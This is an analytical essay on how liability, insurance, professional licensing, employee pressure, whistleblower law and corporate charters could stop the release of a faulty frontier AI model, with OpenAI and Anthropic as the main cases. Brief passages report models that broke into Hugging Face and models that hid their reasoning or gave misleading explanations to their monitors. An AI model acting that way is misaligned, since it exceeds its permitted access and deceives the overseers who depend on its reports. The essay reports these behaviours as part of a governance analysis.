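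### Nuclear insurance

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created a similar system for American nuclear power. Each large plant has to carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the other plants also contribute, up to about $158 million for each reactor. Together, the two layers provide roughly $16 billion, and the law limits the industry's liability to that amount. If damages exceeded it, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more.

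The shared payments give every nuclear operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. The industry's mutual insurer, which covers damage to the plants themselves, has used the institute's ratings in setting premiums, so an operator that neglects safety can pay more for insurance even before it has an accident.

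A comparable AI scheme would depend on that kind of inspection. Suppose five developers each agree to contribute $5 billion after a disaster, whoever causes it. The company in the example then expects to lose only $50 million by releasing its model, which is less than it would expect to lose without the scheme if it had $10 billion of its own. But its four rivals together expect to lose another $200 million. The group as a whole would expect to lose $250 million for a gain of $200 million, so it has reason to stop the release. It can do so only if it can see the fault and has the power to act.

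The legal cap on nuclear liability recreates the judgment-proof problem. The 2011 Fukushima disaster has cost well over $100 billion, many times the American cap. Supporters of the cap reply that private companies would not have built reactors without it. That may be a good reason to subsidise a useful technology, but the public then bears part of the risk.

### Deterrence and lost innovation

Making companies pay more does not always make their products safer. Trout notes that some studies found little or no effect, partly because reputation and regulation already discouraged dangerous products. The effect was stronger in the Texas drilling case, where some companies could otherwise have left others to pay for the damage.

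Liability can also suppress useful products. In the late 1980s Vitek sold jaw implants that contained Teflon, which DuPont made. Many of the implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt, and patients sued DuPont, which had much more money. DuPont and other large suppliers then restricted sales of materials to makers of permanent implants, including those whose devices had no connection to the failed ones.

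*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) compares patents for medical implants with patents for other medical devices before and after liability risk rose for suppliers of implant materials. Implant patenting fell substantially relative to patenting of other devices, while the suppliers' own research on the materials did not change significantly. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful new treatments, but the comparison is good evidence that lawsuits against suppliers can discourage innovation by the companies they supply. In 1998 Congress gave suppliers of implant materials more protection from such lawsuits.

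AI developers also supply other companies. A developer that earns $100,000 a year from a small maker of diagnostic software might stop selling to it if one wrong diagnosis could lead to a $20 million lawsuit. The developer would give up little revenue, but patients could lose a product that was safer than the alternative. The problem is worst where the public benefits are much larger than the developer's revenue, because the developer is liable for harm but is not paid for all the benefits.

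But liability can also increase demand for safer technology. In *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that American states that limited doctors' liability later had fewer medical device patents. Doctors who faced less risk of a lawsuit apparently had less reason to buy technology that prevented mistakes. A hospital that is liable for AI errors might similarly pay more for a model that reliably flags questions it cannot answer.

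## Professional norms, employees and company charters

Courts, insurers and regulators often learn of a fault in a model only after its release, but people inside the company can know about it months earlier. Whether they can stop the release depends on the rules of their profession, their bargaining power as employees, and who controls the company.

### What gives a profession the power to refuse

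American cities generally issue a permit for a large building only if a licensed engineer has sealed the structural plans, so a civil engineer can stop a project by refusing to seal them. Getting a licence usually takes an accredited degree, about four years of supervised work and two exams. The National Society of Professional Engineers tells members to "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public, and state licensing boards impose similar duties. An engineer who seals a dangerous design to please a client can lose the right to practise. Missouri revoked the licences of two engineers after walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed in 1981, killing 114 people. A client can dismiss an engineer who refuses to seal a plan, but must then find another who is willing to risk losing their licence.

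Doctors can also have the power to stop an execution by refusing to take part. In February 2006, two anaesthetists withdrew hours before Michael Morales was due to be executed in California, because they might have had to intervene if he woke up. A federal judge had made their presence a condition of using the state's usual drugs. He allowed another method if licensed medical staff carried it out, but the state found nobody willing and called off the execution. The American Medical Association's code opposes taking part in executions, yet doctors in other states have done so. The refusal worked in California because a court had required the doctors' help.

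Without such a requirement, an expert's objection is only advice. The night before the space shuttle Challenger took off in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, recommended against launching in such cold weather. A senior manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company reversed its recommendation, and all seven astronauts died. Most American states do not require engineers who work for manufacturers to be licensed.

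AI development has almost none of the features that let doctors and civil engineers refuse:

| Feature | Medicine | Civil engineering | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed entry | Needed to practise | Needed to seal plans | None |
| Duty to others | Mainly to patients | Public safety comes first | Only in voluntary codes |
| Loss of licence | A board can end a career | A board can end a career | Nobody can bar a researcher from the field |
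| Approval that the law requires | Prescriptions, for example | Sealed plans | The company chooses who approves a release |

The best-known voluntary code belongs to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. Under its 2018 version, members should take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning. If a system's future risks can't be reliably predicted, members should reassess them frequently or not deploy the system. This condition applies to every frontier model, given what Bengio and colleagues found about tests before deployment. But the ACM's heaviest penalty is expulsion, and researchers can build frontier models without being members.

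McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios about ethical choices at work. Showing participants the code made no significant difference to their answers. People may behave differently in real jobs, but following the code should have been easier in the experiment, where doing so had no downside for them.

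The council that writes American engineering licensing exams introduced one for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Few employers needed licensed software engineers, so few engineers had a reason to get a licence. The ACM had opposed licensing years earlier, arguing that the field knew too little about making software safe and that a licence would give the public false assurance.

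The ACM's objection applies even more strongly to frontier AI. A civil engineer who refuses to seal a plan can cite a building code, but no comparable standard defines when a frontier model is safe, so a board could not easily tell a careful refusal from an excessive one. A legislature could still require a licensed safety engineer to sign each release. The Boeing 737 MAX is a warning, because the people who certified it for the regulator worked for Boeing and many reported undue pressure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*, a former OpenAI safety employee wants AI companies to rely on safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation. These experts would bring habits of caution but would not have the legal powers they had in their old jobs.

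Professional norms can work without licences, as they did when biologists paused their experiments before the Asilomar meeting. But most of those biologists depended on public funders that also wanted caution, whereas researchers who build frontier models mostly depend on the companies whose decisions they would have to oppose.

### Why scarce staff have power, and what weakens it

Few people can train a frontier model, so a company that loses several of them may fall behind. In the worked example, the company is $150 million better off releasing its faulty model than waiting three months, and each month of waiting costs about $67 million. Suppose key researchers threaten to resign over the release. If they are certain to leave, waiting is cheaper when losing them would delay the next model by more than about ten weeks, assuming each month of that delay also costs $67 million. If managers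 think there is only a one-in-four chance that the researchers would leave, the delay would have to be more than nine months.

Shares make an employee's threat to resign less believable. Someone with $5 million in unvested shares, which the company will hand over only if they stay, gives up that sum by resigning. Someone who stays owns part of a company that may lose value if a rival overtakes it. TechRepublic's *Some Generative AI Company Employees Pen Letter Wanting ‘Right to Warn’* describes how, under OpenAI's earlier exit agreements, leavers who criticised the company could allegedly also lose shares they had already earned, which could be worth far more than their salaries. Altman said in May 2024 that he was embarrassed by this and would change the agreement.

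Some employees accept a financial loss to resign. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly in September 2026, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested.

Secrecy also reduces employees' influence. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance* (2024) reports that several OpenAI staff signed the 2024 letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. That was sensible, but a manager who does not know who is objecting cannot tell whether they are hard to replace. Confidentiality also keeps staff from giving outsiders the evidence that would make a warning persuasive.

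Companies can often replace people who leave. OpenAI continued releasing models after Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024. Leike continued safety research at Anthropic, but the staff who remained at OpenAI were probably a little less inclined to object. AI could make researchers easier to replace. Anthropic states in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Employees may therefore have more bargaining power now than they will in a few years.

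### What staff protests achieved

The clearest success of employee pressure was at Google in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google decided not to renew the contract, and soon afterwards published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Google had wanted the work and gave it up after the protest, so staff pressure very probably changed the decision.

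However, the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, though leaked emails suggested that managers hoped for much more later. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies. Google's restraint was also limited. In 2024 it dismissed about 50 people over protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons. It had cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, which probably left the remaining employees with less leverage.

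The "right to warn" letter of June 2024 achieved less inside the companies. Current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, create an anonymous channel for raising concerns with regulators and independent organisations, support open criticism, and end retaliation. Altman had already promised to change OpenAI's exit agreements after journalists revealed them. The letter did not ask any company to hold back a model, and none did so in response. Juliette Powell, who studies employee protests, told TechRepublic that open letters do little without public support, and that putting pressure on boards or withholding investment might be more effective. The letter may have had more influence on legislators, who later adopted some of its ideas.

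In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do. Staff also circulated an open letter that month titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that some employees later urged top executives to pause development. It also reports that after Coxon resigned, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same week.

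Both executives therefore accepted the employees' description of the problem, and even some of their wording. It is less clear that employees caused the executives' decisions. OpenAI's summer pauses followed the Hugging Face attack, which would have worried managers even if no employee had complained. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will admit embedded evaluators but will otherwise slow down only if the whole industry does. That may be too pessimistic, because Anthropic also disclosed in the prospectus that it had unilaterally delayed a training run.

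On 24 November Axios reported, based on more than two dozen sources, that some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought their companies' unreleased models were too dangerous to release, and that some wanted all training of new models to stop. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the employees were unnamed. They said some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to the people monitoring them, and they feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI replied that it had new safety requirements that could slow releases, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", IBTimes UK reported.

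Six days later Amodei announced Anthropic's November restrictions. The Axios report cannot have caused the training delay, which Anthropic had disclosed in October. It could have influenced the limits on releases, but Anthropic is unlikely to have planned those in six days. Employees may have had more influence earlier and in private. Outsiders can't easily tell, because employees whose private objections succeed have no reason to go to the press.

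### Whistleblower protection in California

California's SB 53, the disclosure law described earlier, protects some employees who report a danger. A developer of frontier models cannot punish them, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

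The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors at least every quarter.

An employee who sues has to show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. This resembles the test in the *Mt. Healthy* case, but the company needs stronger proof.

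The law has two large gaps. It does not cover telling a journalist, which is what the sources for the November report did. It also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal acts.

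SB 53 gives the attorney general better information but no power to stop a release. If an employee reports a serious danger a week before launch, the company can legally go ahead as long as it has followed its own framework and the disclosure rules. The employee's warning would matter most inside the company, because it would be difficult for directors to claim later that they hadn't been told.

### Review teams without a veto

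Companies also employ ethics and safety teams whose job is to raise objections. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines how much influence these teams have at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. It uses the term "ethics suppression" for oversight that exists formally but has little effect on decisions. The reviewers may be sincere and well funded, which distinguishes ethics suppression from ethics washing, in which a company adopts ethical language mainly for show.

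Frimpong used public documents, such as company policies, executives' statements and investigative journalism, to compare four companies. He looked at which ethics structures existed, whether they had authority over development or deployment, how strong competition was, whether staff could escalate a concern, and what happened. All four had visible structures, but he concludes that these were mostly advisory and could seldom change an important decision under pressure. Google divided responsibility among engineering, policy, legal, product and research teams, which made disputes harder to settle. He recommends independent review, minimum testing periods and the power to delay a deployment.

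The study describes the problem better than it shows how common it is. Frimpong chose companies that had already had public controversies, so he was likely to find conflict. He interviewed nobody, read no internal records and coded all the documents himself. The causal claim is weak because the study has no comparison group under less competitive pressure. He admits that evidence of conflict is less visible at Microsoft, but still counts the company as support for his theory because it faces similar pressures. Microsoft could equally be a company where oversight works.

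Even so, the distinction is useful for judging a safety team. A large staff and a long report show that a company takes reviews seriously, but the reviews' effect on deployment depends on whose decision stands when the team opposes a release that the product manager supports.

### What a public benefit corporation has to do

Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Directors of an ordinary company generally have to serve its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

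The duty is hard to enforce. Employees, customers and people harmed by a model cannot sue over it. Only shareholders can, and together they must own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, $2 million of its shares if that is less. When investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, 2% was worth about $19 billion. Now that Anthropic is listed, about 24,000 shares at the offering price of $83 would be enough, so a few wealthy people worried about safety could bring a case.

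Shareholders who sued directors for putting safety ahead of profit would probably lose. A court will generally uphold a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal conflict of interest, and chose something that a person of sound judgement could approve. Directors could therefore defend releasing a risky model because it would help scientists, or withholding it because it might help terrorists. The legal form protects directors who choose safety, but it does not require them to do so.

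Anthropic uses this freedom openly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's warning that its decisions may conflict with "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) called Anthropic's public benefit status a bigger deal than OpenAI's non-profit foundation. That seems doubtful, since OpenAI has both the foundation and an operating company with the same status.

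### OpenAI's board before and after 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which had offered to hire them. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who owned valuable equity. Altman returned after five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

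The dispute was not clearly about safety. A review by the law firm WilmerHale later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. But the dispute showed that a board with full legal power can still lose if staff and investors can take the business elsewhere. It was also the industry's strongest use of employee bargaining power so far, and employees used that power to reinstate a chief executive whom their own non-profit board had dismissed.

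OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after dropping a plan that would have ended its non-profit's control. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, obtained further conditions. On safety and security matters, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release. On paper, these conditions make safety a limit on deployment rather than one factor among several.

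In practice, much depends on how the directors estimate the risk, because they can follow the rule and still persuade themselves that a profitable model is safe. The two boards also have nearly the same members, so the foundation is unlikely to overrule the corporation often. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board, which gives him somewhat more independence. The attorneys general could sue if OpenAI broke its commitments, but probably only after the model's release.

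### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic divides control between a trust and its founders. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains the five classes of shares described in the company's prospectus. Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A single Class T share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust elect and remove a majority of the directors. A single Class F share gives the seven co-founders a combined 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other directors.

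The Trust's members have no financial interest in Anthropic. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the Trust is intended to have five trustees, with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trustees do not manage the company and cannot dismiss Amodei themselves. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace them with others who would instruct or dismiss him. That could take longer than the time left before a launch.

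The founders decide by majority how to use their special share, so any four of them can outvote Amodei and the other two. Their voting power does not depend on how much of the company they own. Under the final prospectus, the arrangement begins to end if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, and the share disappears 450 days later. The Trust would keep its right to appoint most of the board.

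This protects the founders from investors who want faster releases, but it doesn't stop the founders from putting their own financial interests ahead of the public's. According to Financial Express, each planned to keep roughly 240 million shares after the offering. At $83 a share, that is about $20 billion. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which would leave each with about $4 billion. Even a founder who keeps the pledge may want the shares to be worth more so that the charity receives more.

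Critics had questioned the Trust's strength long before the listing. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a supermajority of shareholders could override the Trust. They described this as a safeguard in case trustees acted badly, and said the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that shareholders might use this provision to remove the Trust if it limited profits.

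According to Mowshowitz, the founders and employees can now overrule the Trust by acting together. Employees other than the founders have Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters, and Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described these votes as tie-breakers. If Mowshowitz is right, the trustees' power depends on the staff whenever the founders and trustees disagree. At OpenAI in 2023, staff took the chief executive's side. Anthropic's employees might not, since many joined because of its promises about safety, but their votes could also affect the value of their shares.

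Mowshowitz adds that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. People from outside AI can ask useful questions, and Narasimhan knows an industry that has to get its products approved. But they will depend on Anthropic's researchers to tell them when a test result is alarming.

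### Who could stop a release

| Company | Who can refuse directly | Who else could force a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive, the board, or the Safety and Security Committee | The foundation, by replacing directors, or a court if an attorney general sues |
| Anthropic | The chief executive or the board | The Trust, by replacing a majority of directors |
| Meta | The chief executive or the board | Nobody against Zuckerberg's wishes, since he controls most of the votes |
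| Google | Its management or the board of its parent, Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders, who together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes |

The table covers only powers held inside each company or by its owners, so it leaves out regulators. OpenAI has the most explicit power to stop a release, and Anthropic has the outside body with the fewest financial ties to the company. Meta and Google have neither such a power nor such a body, though a controlling founder who cared about safety could stop a release more easily than a divided board.

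### When an objection changes the decision

A professional norm would stop the company in the worked example from releasing its faulty model, regardless of the $200 million gain, if the law required a qualified person to sign off on the release and none would. As long as the company can choose who approves its releases, the norm mainly affects how carefully staff write up the fault.

Employees can change the decision if enough hard-to-replace people are prepared to leave before the launch and managers believe them. The company is still applying a commercial criterion, because it waits to avoid losing more than $150 million. If the gain from releasing rose to $600 million, the same threat might fail.

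A charter can limit deployment only if someone with the power to stop a release learns of a fault in time and can use that power without losing it. Directors and trustees seldom run tests themselves, so the evaluator who found the fault would have to reach them before the launch, which might be only a week away, and trust them not to tell her manager that she had complained.
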